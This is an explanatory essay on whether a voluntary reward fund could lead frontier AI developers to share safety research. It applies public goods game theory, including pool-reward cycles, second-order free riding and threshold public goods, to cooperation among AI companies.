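# Can a reward fund for contributors to shared AI safety research overcome free riding on the fund itself?

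## What problem is the reward fund meant to solve?

A reward fund, also called a pool reward, collects voluntary payments from members of a group and divides them among those who have contributed to a common project. Game theorists have proposed it as a remedy for free riding, which means benefiting from other people's contributions without making your own. In artificial intelligence, the group would be the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), and the common project would be research that makes those models safer. The fund would give each developer a reason to share its safety research instead of waiting for its rivals to do the work. But developers can also free ride on the fund itself, by sharing research and collecting the reward without ever paying in.

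In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of other American AI companies soon voiced support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Slowing down is hard for a company that expects a rival to keep going. Sharing safety research is less demanding than slowing a product schedule, but it runs into a similar difficulty.

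### Safety research as a public good

A public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who did not pay for it. One person's use of it leaves no less for others, and excluding people who refuse to pay is impractical. National defense is the standard example in Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities* (2023), since an army that protects some residents of an area also protects their neighbors. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) add the examples of a stable climate and the eradication of disease. They reason that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company pays the full cost of its safety measures but gets only part of the benefit.

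The fund would reward shared safety research, meaning the methods, tools, test results and incident findings that a developer makes available to its rivals. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, writes that developers could usefully exchange tests that one company runs on another's models, reports of accidents and near misses, and techniques for alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend). Some of this already happens. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in a pilot exercise, and OpenAI published its findings. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, announced an information-sharing agreement among its members, though Felstead found very few public details of how it works. By September 2026 OpenAI was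 working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address safety problems, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

A published test for deceptive behavior has both properties of a public good. Any rival can run it, and the company that wrote it can still use it just as well. A developer could exclude rivals by keeping its findings in-house, but they would still get part of the benefit because all the developers share the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which a catastrophe at any one company destroys every company's long-run stake. With three equal companies, each counts only a third of the harm that its own haste does to the industry. The model is about speed and holds safety effort fixed, but the same arithmetic applies to safety spending. A company that pays to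 reduce the shared danger gets a third of the value and bears the full cost.

The value of such research is harder to estimate. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a year of safety research using 5 percent of a company's computing power cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. Some of this benefit is lost because companies that feel safer race faster. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if companies kept the same speed, but only to 66 percent once they adjusted it. These numbers come from a scenario rather than from measurements, but they suggest that a successful fund would improve safety somewhat less than the research would if companies didn't speed up.

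Some safety work needs no reward fund because it is profitable. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of hallucination, the tendency of language models to present made-up information as fact. A company that fixed it would win customers, so companies already invest in fixing it. Research on rare catastrophes brings no such reliable advantage. Exploratory research of this kind also has high upfront costs, and competitors benefit from the results. Trout therefore calls safety research "essentially a public good".

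The direct evidence that safety research is neglected is weaker than the argument that it is. Trout cites press reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and a survey of machine learning experts in which 70 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey measures opinion about the total amount of research, so it cannot show that free riding causes the shortage.

Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety measures also advance capabilities. A developer that shares such work loses part of its lead over competitors. That loss appears in no research budget, but it is as much a part of what the developer gives up by contributing as spending on salaries and chips.

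### The linear public goods game

The linear public goods game reduces the situation to arithmetic. Shinada and Yamagishi, in *Punishing free riders*, had students at Hokkaido University play a small version for real money. Each of three players received 800 yen and decided, without knowing what the others would do, how much of it to give away. For every yen a player gave, each of the other two received a yen. If players could only give everything or nothing, they would finish with these amounts:

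| Choices | Each giver ends with | Each keeper ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All three give | 1,600 yen | – |
| Two give, one keeps | 800 yen | 2,400 yen |
| One gives, two keep | 0 yen | 1,600 yen |
| All three keep | – | 800 yen |

A player ends up 800 yen richer by keeping the money than by giving it, whatever the other two do. If all three keep it, they finish with 800 yen each, half of what they would have had if everyone had given. With no prospect of punishment, the students gave about 240 yen on average, or 30 percent of what they had. Pure selfishness therefore predicts too little giving, at least among students, but they still kept most of the money.

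A developer differs from those players in one respect, since it can use its own research. The general form of the game allows for that. Suppose there are *n* developers, *m* of them contribute research, and each contribution costs *c*. Each contribution produces a total benefit of *r* times *c*, which all *n* developers share equally. The payoffs are

$$\text{non-contributor: } \frac{rcm}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{contributor: } \frac{rcm}{n} - c$$

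A developer that contributes *c* gets back *rc/n*, so it loses whenever *r* is smaller than *n*. The group gains whenever *r* is larger than 1, so the dilemma arises when *r* is between 1 and *n*. With five developers and an *r* of 3, a dollar of research produces three dollars of benefit, but the company that spent the dollar receives only 60 cents. Hallucination research falls outside the dilemma because the company that does it receives enough of the benefit to cover its spending.

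The word "linear" means that every contribution adds the same amount, which is a simplifying assumption and not a finding about safety research. The basic game also has players move once, with no chance to bargain. That may overstate the free-riding problem among frontier developers, who are a small group. The economist James Buchanan expected free riding in large groups but thought that members of small ones adapt to each other and sometimes cooperate, as Marciano (2021) recounts in *James Buchanan*.

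### Who pays for the rewards?

The usual remedy is to change the payoffs. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) the economist Mancur Olson argued that rational members of a large group will act in the common interest only if they face a selective incentive: something that treats those who contribute differently from those who do not. It can be a reward or a punishment. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, turned this into a formal condition. Fitted to the linear game, it says that a developer will contribute if

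$$R + P > c - \frac{rc}{n}$$

where *R* is the reward for contributing and *P* the penalty for not contributing. The right-hand side is the developer's net loss from contributing. For the company making the decision, a reward of ten million dollars and a fine of ten million dollars work equally well.

Rewards and penalties are very different for whoever supplies them. Rewards go to those who contribute, so the bill grows with success, whereas penalties fall on those who hold out, and nobody needs to be punished if everyone contributes. Oliver concludes that rewards suit projects in which a few contributors are enough, and penalties suit projects that need nearly everyone. However, penalties are harder to start. *Rewards and the evolution of cooperation in public good games* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) points out that a single volunteer can start a reward fund but could hardly support a system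 of sanctions covering a whole group. Rivals with no common authority over them therefore have a good reason to consider rewards first.

But someone has to put up the money, and Oliver saw that doing so itself "provides a public good." Suppose one company's reward money persuades another to share a safety method. Every developer then gets the method, including those that contributed nothing to the reward, so each would prefer that somebody else finance it. Shinada and Yamagishi call this the second-order public good dilemma and credit Oliver with it. Price et al. (2002), citing 1986 work by Toshio Yamagishi, describe the same problem for punishment, where each potential punisher does better by leaving the punishing to others.

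First-order free riding is enjoying the public good without contributing to it. Second-order free riding is contributing to the public good but not to the rewards or punishments that get others to contribute.

The second-order problem may be milder than the first-order one. Oliver notes that supplying an incentive and contributing to the project have different costs, so an actor may find the incentive worth paying for even when a direct contribution is not. One can also reward the people who give out rewards, as charity campaigns do when they hold luncheons for business leaders who press their employees to donate, but someone still has to pay for these additional rewards.

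### How the fund would work

A reward fund deals with first-order free riding by making its payout a club good, a benefit that can be withheld from non-members. Buchanan introduced the category in 1965, arguing that "few, if any, goods satisfy the conditions of extreme collectiveness". Marciano describes a club as a group whose members share the cost of something such as a swimming pool and admit only those who have paid the fee.

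The payout of a reward fund fits that description loosely. It excludes non-contributors, but members have to divide the money among themselves, whereas swimmers can share a pool without dividing it. A more serious difference is that a swimmer's admission fee also pays for the pool, while a developer qualifies for the reward fund by contributing research, and paying into the fund is a separate, voluntary act.

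Sasaki and Uchida designed their fund for public goods in general, with clean energy among their examples, not for AI. Applied to frontier AI developers, it would run in rounds of perhaps a year. Before each round, any developer could choose to pay a fixed sum *c'* into the fund. The developers would then decide whether to contribute safety research. At the end of the round, the fund would pay out *r'* times the total paid in, split equally among all developers that had contributed research, whether or not they had paid in.

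The multiplier *r'* has to be greater than 1, and the extra value has to come from somewhere. Sasaki and Uchida treat it as interest. For AI developers, a government or charity might provide it by matching the payments. It might also come from paying out in a form, such as computing time, that is worth more to the recipients than it costs the givers.

A contribution would be any safety method, tool, test result or incident finding that a developer releases in a form its rivals can use. Work kept in-house would not count, and neither would a promise to slow down. In the model, every contribution has the same known cost and is either made or not. Real research contributions vary in size, so the fund would need a minimum standard and someone to apply it. The Frontier Model Forum already has an AI Safety Fund, but it supports independent research and does not reward member companies for sharing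 their own.

The model leaves each developer three strategies. All three enjoy the shared research, and they differ in what they put in and take out:

| Strategy | Contributes research | Pays into the fund | Draws from the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-funding contributor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Non-contributor | No | No | No |

In Sasaki and Uchida's terms, a developer that contributes research and pays into the fund is a rewarder, one that contributes research but doesn't pay in is a cooperator, and one that does neither is a defector. The defector is the first-order free rider and the cooperator is the second-order free rider. Sasaki and Uchida leave out developers that pay in but contribute no research, which would simply be donors.

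To do its job, such a fund must withstand two problems. First, developers can draw from it without ever paying in. A developer that contributes research but no money gets the same share as a funder, so every funder has an ongoing incentive to stop paying. Second, some contributions may be impossible to verify. The fund can exclude non-contributors only if it can tell useful research from filler. If a developer can relabel a routine product test as safety research and collect a share, the payout is no longer a club good, and the funders are paying companies that have shared nothing useful.

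## How does the fund start, and why does it unravel?

A single developer can start the fund at a profit if the fund multiplier is high enough. But as more companies share research, each funder gets back less of its own payment, until it earns more by keeping its money and still collecting the reward. Once companies stop paying, sharing research earns no reward, so they stop sharing too. *Replicator dynamics in public goods games with reward funds* (Sasaki and Unemi, 2011) shows this cycle in the original version of the model. Sasaki and Uchida later restated the payoffs in a form that is easy to check by hand.

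### What each strategy earns

With *i* funders among the *m* developers that contributed research, each contributor's share of the payout is *c'r'i/m*. If *B* stands for the benefit that every developer gets from the shared research, the payoffs are

$$\text{funder: } B - c + \frac{c'r'i}{m} - c'$$

$$\text{non-funding contributor: } B - c + \frac{c'r'i}{m}$$

$$\text{non-contributor: } B$$

In any round, a non-funding contributor earns exactly *c'* more than a funder. It earns more than a non-contributor only if its share of the payout exceeds *c*, the cost of its research.

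*B* usually depends on how many developers contribute. In the linear public goods game, it equals *rcm/n*. Holding *B* constant simplifies the arithmetic but means assuming that a company's own research doesn't affect the benefit it receives. This makes contributing look somewhat less attractive than it is in the linear game.

### The start condition

If nobody is contributing, the first developer to share research and pay into the fund is the only one entitled to the payout. Both *i* and *m* equal 1, so it pays in *c'* and gets back *r'c'*. With *B* constant, it comes out ahead of doing nothing if

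$$c'(r' - 1) > c$$

The left-hand side is the profit on its payment and the right-hand side is the cost of its research. In the linear game the developer also gets back *rc/n* from its own research, which lowers the bar:

$$c'(r' - 1) > c\left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right)$$

Whether players get a share of the return on their own contributions can decide whether a fund starts at all. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) gives an example with five players, a public-good multiplier of 3, a fund multiplier of 2, and a cost of 1 each for contributing and for paying into the fund. A lone funder makes a profit of 1 on its payment and a net loss of only 0.4 on its contribution, so the fund starts easily. If the player got nothing from its own contribution, it would only break even.

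The fund needs no critical mass. Whether two, three or five developers all contribute and pay in, *i* equals *m* and each receives *r'c'*. As long as everyone who shares research also pays in, the fifth company therefore gains as much as the first from being a funder rather than doing nothing.

With a multiplier of 1, however, the fund only redistributes the payments it collects, so no company has a reason to go first and the fund never starts. A lone funder gets its own payment back but still has to pay for the research. If four more companies joined, the five would only be returning one another's money, and each would lose *c*, or *c*(1 − *r/n*) in the linear game.

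The fund can start with a smaller multiplier if payments are larger. With *B* constant, the start condition is equivalent to *r'* > 1 + *c/c'*. If a payment costs as much as a research contribution, the multiplier has to exceed 2. If payments are ten times as large, anything above 1.1 is enough. But larger payments don't reduce the extra value the fund needs, since the surplus on the first funder's payment must still exceed the cost of its research. Sasaki and colleagues compare the arrangement to a matching fund. A charity that matched the payments would spend more on the first funder than the research cost, so it could have bought the research directly. In the linear game, the charity has to cover only the part of the cost that the developer doesn't recover from its own research.

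### When paying in stops being worthwhile

A developer that has already contributed research can ask what it would lose by keeping its payment. The payment adds *r'c'* to the total payout, and the developer gets one *m*-th of that. It saves *c'* by not paying and loses *r'c'/m*, so paying in is worthwhile only while

$$m < r'$$

where *m* includes the developer itself. Once the number of contributors exceeds the fund multiplier, every funder would earn more by continuing to share research without paying. It doesn't matter how many of the others are paying, or how expensive the research is.

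A dollar paid into the fund returns *r'/m* dollars to the developer that paid it, just as a dollar spent on research returns *r/n*. The fund is therefore a second public goods game, open only to developers that contributed in the first. Unlike the first, it starts small. With one or two players, most of each payment comes back to the developer that made it. Each developer that starts sharing research because of the reward makes the group larger, which makes paying into the fund less attractive.

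A high enough multiplier would remove the problem. In a model with the same two-stage structure, Salahshour (2020), *Evolution of cooperation and consistent personalities in public goods games*, notes that the second stage stops being a dilemma when its multiplier exceeds the group size. For five developers, each dollar paid in would have to become more than five dollars paid out. If a payment costs as much as a research contribution and *B* is constant, the fund doesn't start with a multiplier below 2, starts and then unravels with one between 2 and 5, and keeps everyone paying with one above 5.

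### An example with five developers

Sasaki and Uchida illustrate their model with groups of five, a cost of 0.1 each for the contribution and the payment, and a fund multiplier of 2.5. The unit is the full value of the public good to one developer, so a contribution costs a tenth of that value. The sequence here applies their formulas and figures to developers deciding one after another, a case they don't describe. It holds *B* constant and measures every payoff against doing nothing.

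| Who decides | Already taking part | Contribute and pay in | Contribute only | Do neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | Nobody | 0.050 | −0.100 | 0 |
| Second developer | One funder | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Third developer | Two funders | 0.050 | 0.067 | 0 |

The first developer spends 0.1 on research and pays 0.1 into the fund. It receives 0.25, for a gain of 0.05. If it contributed research without paying in, there would be no fund to reward it.

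If the second developer also pays in, the fund pays out 0.5 and each developer receives 0.25, so both gain 0.05. If the second developer shares research without paying, the first developer's payment produces a payout of 0.25, which the two split. The second developer then receives 0.125 for research that cost 0.1, a gain of only 0.025, so it does better by paying.

The order reverses for the third developer, so it keeps its money. As a funder it would gain 0.05, like the other two. If it contributes research but no money, it receives a third of the 0.5 that the existing payments produce, or 0.167, for a net gain of 0.067.

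The two funders now receive 0.167 each instead of 0.25. Since each has spent 0.2, each loses 0.033. If one of them stopped paying but kept sharing research, the payout would fall to 0.25, its third would be worth 0.083, and it would still lose 0.017. It can avoid any loss by leaving altogether, so it does. The other funder must now split a payout of 0.25 with the third developer. Its loss grows to 0.075, and it leaves as well. The third developer is left sharing research with no fund to pay for it. Its best move is to pay into the fund itself, as the first developer did, and the process starts again.

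The companies might react in a different order. If the third developer reacted as soon as the first funder left, it would start paying in, because paying would raise its gain from 0.025 to 0.05. The fund would again have two funders, and some other company would again profit by joining without paying.

No order of moves leads to a stable outcome. A funder has no reason to change course only if there are at most two contributors and both of them pay, but then one of the remaining companies gains by joining. If nobody pays, any company that shares research loses 0.1 by doing so and stops. If nobody shares or pays, one company gains 0.05 by starting the fund.

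Participation rises and falls more in the linear game. With a public-good multiplier of 3, each company recovers 0.06 of the 0.1 it spends on research, so its net cost is 0.04. After two companies have become funders, the third, fourth and fifth gain 0.127, 0.085 and 0.06 respectively by sharing research without paying into the fund. If all of them join before the funders reconsider, all five companies share research while only two pay. The first funder to reconsider then stops paying but keeps sharing, because a fifth of the remaining payout is worth 0.05, slightly more than the net cost of its research. The remaining funder would be 0.09 worse off staying than leaving, so it leaves. That ends the reward, and the other four no longer have a reason to share.

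### How the strategies spread through a population

Sasaki and Unemi analyze an infinitely large population instead of five companies taking turns. Groups form at random, play the game once and dissolve. Everyone has to take part in the public goods game, players have no reputations, and they never meet the same group again, so any cooperation must come from the rewards.

Strategies spread according to the replicator dynamics, a model in which those that earn more than average become more common. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, derive it from imitation. From time to time a player compares its payoff with that of another player picked at random. If the other earned more, the player may copy its strategy, with a probability proportional to the difference. The share *x* of players using a strategy *S* then changes at the rate

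$$\dot{x}_S = x_S\,(P_S - \bar{P})$$

where *P* is the average payoff of the strategy and *P* with a bar is the average over the whole population. For example, if half the players are funders and half are non-contributors, the funders earn 0.05 more than *B* and the population as a whole earns 0.025 more. The share of funders therefore grows by 0.5 × 0.025, or 1.25 percentage points per unit of time.

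Using the same figures and a constant *B*, the cycle has these steps:

1. In a population of non-contributors, a rare funder earns 0.05 more than everyone else. Funders spread.
2. In a population of funders, each earns 0.05. A rare player that contributes without paying gets a fifth of the payout from four payments, or 0.2, and earns 0.1 after its research costs. Non-funding contributors spread.
3. In a population of non-funding contributors, the fund is empty and each player loses 0.1. A rare non-contributor loses nothing. Non-contributors spread, unless the public good depends on a minimum number of contributors, and the population returns to where it began.

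As in rock-paper-scissors, each option beats one of the others and loses to the third. Second-order free riders drive out the funders but can't survive for long without them.

### Why funders can earn more on average

Funders can recover because they can earn more on average than non-funding contributors, even though they earn 0.1 less in every group that contains both types. This is possible because the two types aren't always in the same groups. Sasaki and colleagues identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within each group reverses when averaged across groups. They describe it in a version of the game that players may refuse to join, but it also occurs when everyone has to play.

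Three groups of five are enough to produce it, again with payoffs measured against doing nothing:

| Group | Each funder earns | Each non-funding contributor earns |
|---|---|---|
| Two funders, three non-contributors | 0.050 | – |
| One non-funding contributor, four non-contributors | – | −0.100 |
| One funder, one non-funding contributor, three non-contributors | −0.075 | 0.025 |
| Average over all players of that type | 0.008 | −0.038 |

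The funder in the last group does much worse than its partner. But a non-funding contributor depends on someone else's payment, and when contributors are scarce, its group often has no one who pays. A funder always benefits from at least its own payment.

How scarce contributors need to be follows from the erosion condition. A payment returns *r'/m* of its value to the player who made it, so what matters in a large population is the average of 1/*m* over the groups a contributor might land in. Hauert and colleagues calculated this kind of average for players who can opt out of a public goods game. Applied to the fund, with *z* as the share of non-contributors in the population, it means that funders earn more than non-funding contributors when

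$$r' \cdot \frac{1 - z^n}{n(1 - z)} > 1$$

For groups of five and a multiplier of 2.5, funders have the advantage only when more than about 52 percent of the population contributes nothing. One fixed group of developers requires no averaging, so the turning point is the number of contributors at which *m* passes *r'*.

### How much research the cycle produces

With *B* constant, Sasaki and Uchida find one mixture of the three strategies at which the shares stay the same. From any other mixture that contains all three, the population cycles around that point indefinitely. The point is at about 52 percent non-contributors, 32 percent funders and 16 percent non-funding contributors, according to their formulas. Over a full cycle, an average of at least 48 percent of players contribute to the public good, whereas none would in the long run without the fund.

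The fund doesn't by itself make its members richer. In Hauert and colleagues' optional game, each strategy's payoff averaged over a full cycle was no better than what players got by staying out. The same method gives a similar result here when *B* is constant. Gains in the good phases exactly cancel losses in the bad ones, and over a full cycle the surplus from outside equals the cost of the research contributed. The fund is then an indirect way to subsidize research, and its value depends on what the research is worth.

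In the linear game, that value can be substantial. With a public-good multiplier of 3, the average player gains at least 0.115 over a cycle, compared with 0 if nobody contributes and 0.2 if everybody contributes without a fund. The outside surplus only has to cover the players' net losses, which are 0.04 per contribution. At the balance point, the group could repay that surplus and still be better off by about 0.096 per player.

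Raising the multiplier brings in more research but a smaller proportion of funders. If *B* stays constant and the multiplier rises from 2.5 to 4, the share of players contributing research at the balance point rises from 48 to 80 percent, but the proportion of those contributors who pay into the fund falls from two thirds to one third. A more generous fund is also more attractive to companies that want to draw on it without paying. In Salahshour's simulations, raising the second-stage multiplier from 3.8 to 8.8 likewise led more players to contribute in the first stage and free ride in the second.

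The endless, regular cycle is more sensitive to the model's assumptions than the basic incentives are. Hauert and colleagues warn that the closed loops in their model are a special case, and the loops around the fund's balance point have the same mathematical form. When Sasaki and colleagues gave contributions diminishing returns, their version of the cycle settled into a steady mix of the three strategies. With increasing returns, its swings grew more extreme. If the first few safety results are the most valuable, a fund might therefore settle with some companies paying, some only sharing research and some doing neither.

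Salahshour's model is a useful check because it was built to explain something else, why some individuals consistently cooperate and others don't. Players in groups of ten play a public goods game, and only those who contribute may enter a second one. When contributions cost the same in both games, cooperation starts under the same condition as the linear start condition above. In his example, the second game's multiplier has to exceed 1.82. At a multiplier of 2, a small number of players who contribute in both games survived. At 3.8 the population cycled, and at 8.8 it settled into a steady mixture. These results held both in the equations and in a simulated population of 5,000 players who occasionally changed strategy at random. When random changes were rarer, cycling was possible over a wider range of multipliers.

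Rewards don't produce this cycle when the money is guaranteed. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation* (Sasaki, 2013) analyzes games in which an institution charges every participant a compulsory fee, so nobody can free ride on the reward pot by withholding payment. The pot is a fixed amount per participant, and contributors share it. If everyone has to take part, a moderate pot leads to a stable mixture of contributors and non-contributors. When few contribute, their large shares attract others, but the shares shrink as more people contribute, and some then stop contributing. A larger pot, worth more per participant than a contribution costs, gets everyone to contribute.

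## Can cooperation outlast the fund?

Companies stop sharing their research at the end of the cycle because the reward was their only reason to share it. Sasaki and Uchida found that contributors have another reason if the public good requires a minimum number of them and falling short is risky enough. The fund still rises and collapses, but they keep contributing without it.

### A public good with a threshold

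A threshold public good arrives in full only if at least *k* members of the group contribute. The benefit to each developer is then a step function of *m*, the number of contributors:

$$B(m) = \begin{cases} 1 - p & \text{if } m < k \\ 1 & \text{if } m \ge k \end{cases}$$

The risk factor *p* is the share of the benefit that everyone loses, on average, if the group misses the threshold. At *p* = 0 the threshold makes no difference, and at *p* = 1 a group that misses it gets nothing. A value of 0.5 could mean an even chance of losing the whole benefit.

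The simplest case is the one in which all *n* developers must contribute. Suppose they all do, and there is no fund. Each earns 1 − *c*. A developer that stops contributing saves *c*, but it also drags the group below the threshold and earns 1 − *p*. It will keep contributing if 1 − *c* is larger than 1 − *p*, which means

$$p > c$$

With the cost of 0.1 from the earlier example, any risk above 10 percent is enough to make contributing worthwhile. If one missing contributor raised a company's chance of losing $50 billion by 10 percentage points, that company would spend up to $5 billion to avoid being the missing contributor.

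It would contribute only while every other company did too. If *k* is 2 or more and nobody else contributes, a single company that starts will pay *c* and change nothing, however large the risk. Doing nothing is therefore as stable as cooperating, and the difficulty is moving from doing nothing to cooperating.

In a large population that forms random groups, the difficulty has a size. A contribution matters only if exactly *k* − 1 of the other group members contribute. If *x* is the share of the population that contributes, contributing pays when

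$$p\binom{n-1}{k-1}x^{k-1}(1-x)^{n-k} > c$$

For groups of five, a cost of 0.1 and a risk factor of 0.5, this formula gives the following results without a fund:

| Contributors required out of five | Share that must already contribute for cooperation to grow | Share that contributes once the population settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 2 | 6% | 55% |
| 3 | 24% | 76% |
| 4 | 45% | 94% |
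| 5 | 67% | 100% |

A demanding threshold produces more cooperation but makes it harder to start. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, found the same pattern in a similar game where players who miss the target risk losing the money they kept. Without that risk, contributors died out no matter how many there were at the start.

### How the fund gets a group over the threshold

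With a threshold, funders still spread through a population of non-contributors and are then replaced by players who contribute to the public good but not to the fund. By then, most of the population is contributing, which puts it beyond the barrier in the table. When the reward disappears, quitting would put the public good at risk, so most players keep contributing.

Sasaki and Uchida found that the population reaches this state from any mixture of the three strategies if the reward is large enough to start the fund and *p* is above a critical value. If the threshold requires every group member to contribute, the whole population ends up contributing. If it requires only some of them, contributors and non-contributors settle into a stable mixture. If *p* is below the critical value, the cycle continues.

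The critical value is lowest when everyone must contribute. For groups of five and a cost of 0.1, it is 0.1 if all five must contribute and about 0.27 if only three must. It is higher with three because a player in a random group can't be sure that its contribution matters. A fixed group of companies that can see one another's contributions doesn't have this problem. If three contributors are required and exactly three companies contribute, each of them knows that it is needed, and *p* > *c* is again enough.

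Suppose the public good in the earlier example requires three of the five developers to contribute, and *p* is 0.5. The first two again contribute and pay into the fund, each gaining 0.05. The third again shares research without paying, which takes the group over the threshold and raises everyone's benefit from 0.5 to 1. The two funders now pay 0.033 more than they get back from the fund. Without a threshold, they left at this stage, but now each would lose half the value of the public good by leaving, so they stop paying and keep sharing research. A fourth company may join while the fund still has money, but the group then shrinks back to three. The fund ends up empty, and three companies share research while the other two benefit without contributing.

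If all five companies have to contribute, the outcome depends on the order in which they move. The two funders may give up after the third company joins but before the fourth and fifth do, and then the fund has to start again. If the fourth and fifth join before the funders give up, the group reaches the threshold and nobody has a reason to leave. Companies that reconsider one at a time in random order will eventually move in an order that works, but free riding on the fund can delay this.

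Second-order free riding still drives the funders out, but this is harmless because the group no longer needs the money by the time it runs out. In Psychologie Aktuell's *Social optimum or otherwise collective failure*, Sasaki compares the fund to a subsidy law that contains its own expiry conditions. Sasaki and colleagues later found that rewards play a similar temporary role in a model with punishment, where the fund helps a system of penalties get started and then disappears.

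Chance can also get players over the barrier without a fund. Santos and Pacheco found that random changes of strategy and mistakes in copying others were enough in a population of 50 players when the risk was high. Wherever the players began, they spent most of their time in states where cooperation prevailed. Chance is less helpful to five companies that must all take part, because four of them would have to start contributing at about the same time, each at a loss, before the fifth had a reason to follow.

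### What people do when the risk is uncertain

These decisions depend on the risk that players perceive. Milinski and colleagues tested the effect of this risk in 2008 with a game about dangerous climate change. Groups of six students had to raise €120 over ten rounds from the €40 given to each student. If a group missed the target, its members lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent. At 90 percent, half the groups reached the target and the others narrowly missed it. At the two lower probabilities, groups generally failed.

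Those failures weren't necessarily mistakes. Meeting the target cost each student €20 on average and left them with €20. A student in a group that contributed nothing could expect to keep €4 at the highest risk, €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest. The students cooperated at the highest risk, where it was clearly worth it for the group, but even then only half the groups succeeded.

Another problem for developers is that nobody knows how much safety research is enough. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that when players knew where a threshold lay, fear of crossing it made them almost certain to avoid it. This held even when they were unsure how bad the consequences would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold lay.

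The reason is the step function. Suppose instead that the required number of contributors among five developers is equally likely to be any number from one to five. Each contribution then adds 1/5 to the chance of success, whatever the others do, so contributing is worthwhile only if *p*/5 is larger than *c*. At a cost of 0.1, the risk factor has to exceed 0.5 instead of 0.1. Below that, the developers face an ordinary public goods game, and cooperation will not outlast the fund.

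This is a serious objection to applying Sasaki and Uchida's result to safety research as a whole, but it is weaker for narrower projects with a recognizable point of completion. For instance, a shared incident database may be of little use until most developers report to it, and they could agree in advance on how many developers need to report.

### Does safety need every developer, or only one?

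The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished public goods by how individual efforts combine. The supply of a weakest-link good depends on whoever does least, as with a sea wall that lets water in at its lowest point, while a best-shot good depends on whoever does most, as when one inventor solves a problem for everyone. In Sasaki and Uchida's model, a weakest-link good has a threshold of *n* and a best-shot good has a threshold of 1.

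Free riding is harder with a weakest-link good, because no one else can make up for a member who does nothing. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer) strongly confirmed the prediction that free riding would be least common with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods. But *One bad apple spoils the barrel* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) found that uncertainty about the target threshold did particular damage when others couldn't offset one person's low contribution.

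Avoiding an accident is much like a weakest-link good. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns of an "AI Three Mile Island" (after the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania), where one developer's failure would damage the reputation of the whole industry. Restraint in the race for capabilities has the same structure in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two companies and makes the danger depend on whichever is further ahead. Both companies race when the danger is low, and only mutual restraint can last when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can persist, so a temporary incentive could have a permanent effect there. However, the model doesn't include a reward fund, and restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress.

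This argument also works without a sharp threshold. Suppose each careless developer has an independent 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that wipes out the benefit for everyone. If the other four developers are careless, a fifth that becomes careful raises the chance of avoiding disaster by only 8 percentage points, because one of the others will probably cause one anyway. If the other four are careful, it raises the chance by 20 points. If care costs 0.1, it is worthwhile only in the second case, so universal carelessness and universal care are both stable.

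Once one company publishes a reliable way to detect deception in models, a second invention of the same method adds little. Blomquist and colleagues classify fundamental advances in robustness and formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets a specification) as best-shot goods. They treat basic safety capabilities and monitoring as weakest-link goods, since unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. They describe shared assessment standards as an aggregate effort, which requires broad participation.

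A reward fund is much less useful for a best-shot good. If *p* is larger than *c*, one company will do the research without a reward, although each would prefer another to do it first. Adding a fund would attract a second company and perhaps a third, whose results might duplicate the first company's. These additional companies would take part only for the reward, so the fund would keep rising and falling while the group got a result it would have had anyway.

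Research can fail, so some duplication is useful. If each independent attempt at a method has a 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 51 percent with two attempts and 66 percent with three. A fund could also help when a project is worth its cost to the group but not to any single company. In that case, cooperation doesn't need to outlast the fund, because the published method will still be available. A fund that collapsed after one breakthrough would still have succeeded, but the next problem would need new money.

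### Producing a method and adopting it

Sharing a safety method and using it are separate decisions. One developer is enough to produce the method, but preventing accidents may require every developer to adopt it.

Disease control has the same division. Scientists need to invent a vaccine only once, but eradication requires the disease to disappear from every country. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* therefore treats eradication as a weakest-link problem even when a fully effective vaccine exists. Smallpox eradication had a benefit-cost ratio of about 90 to 1, yet all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during the program's first seven years.

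Barrett also shows why a country may not cooperate even when it is the last holdout. By eliminating a disease at home, the last country would eradicate it worldwide, but it counts only the benefit to itself. Vaccination elsewhere has already reduced its risk of importing infections, so it gains less from taking the final step. In Sasaki and Uchida's model, by contrast, a developer gains most from contributing when everyone else has contributed. AI accidents would fit their model better if each careless company were a separate source of danger, as in the example above. They would fit Barrett's better if safety work at other companies also protected the one that did none, for instance by making society better at containing an accident.

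AI already has a gap between producing safety methods and adopting them. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They conclude that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt good practices. This weakens the case for a fund that pays only for new research.

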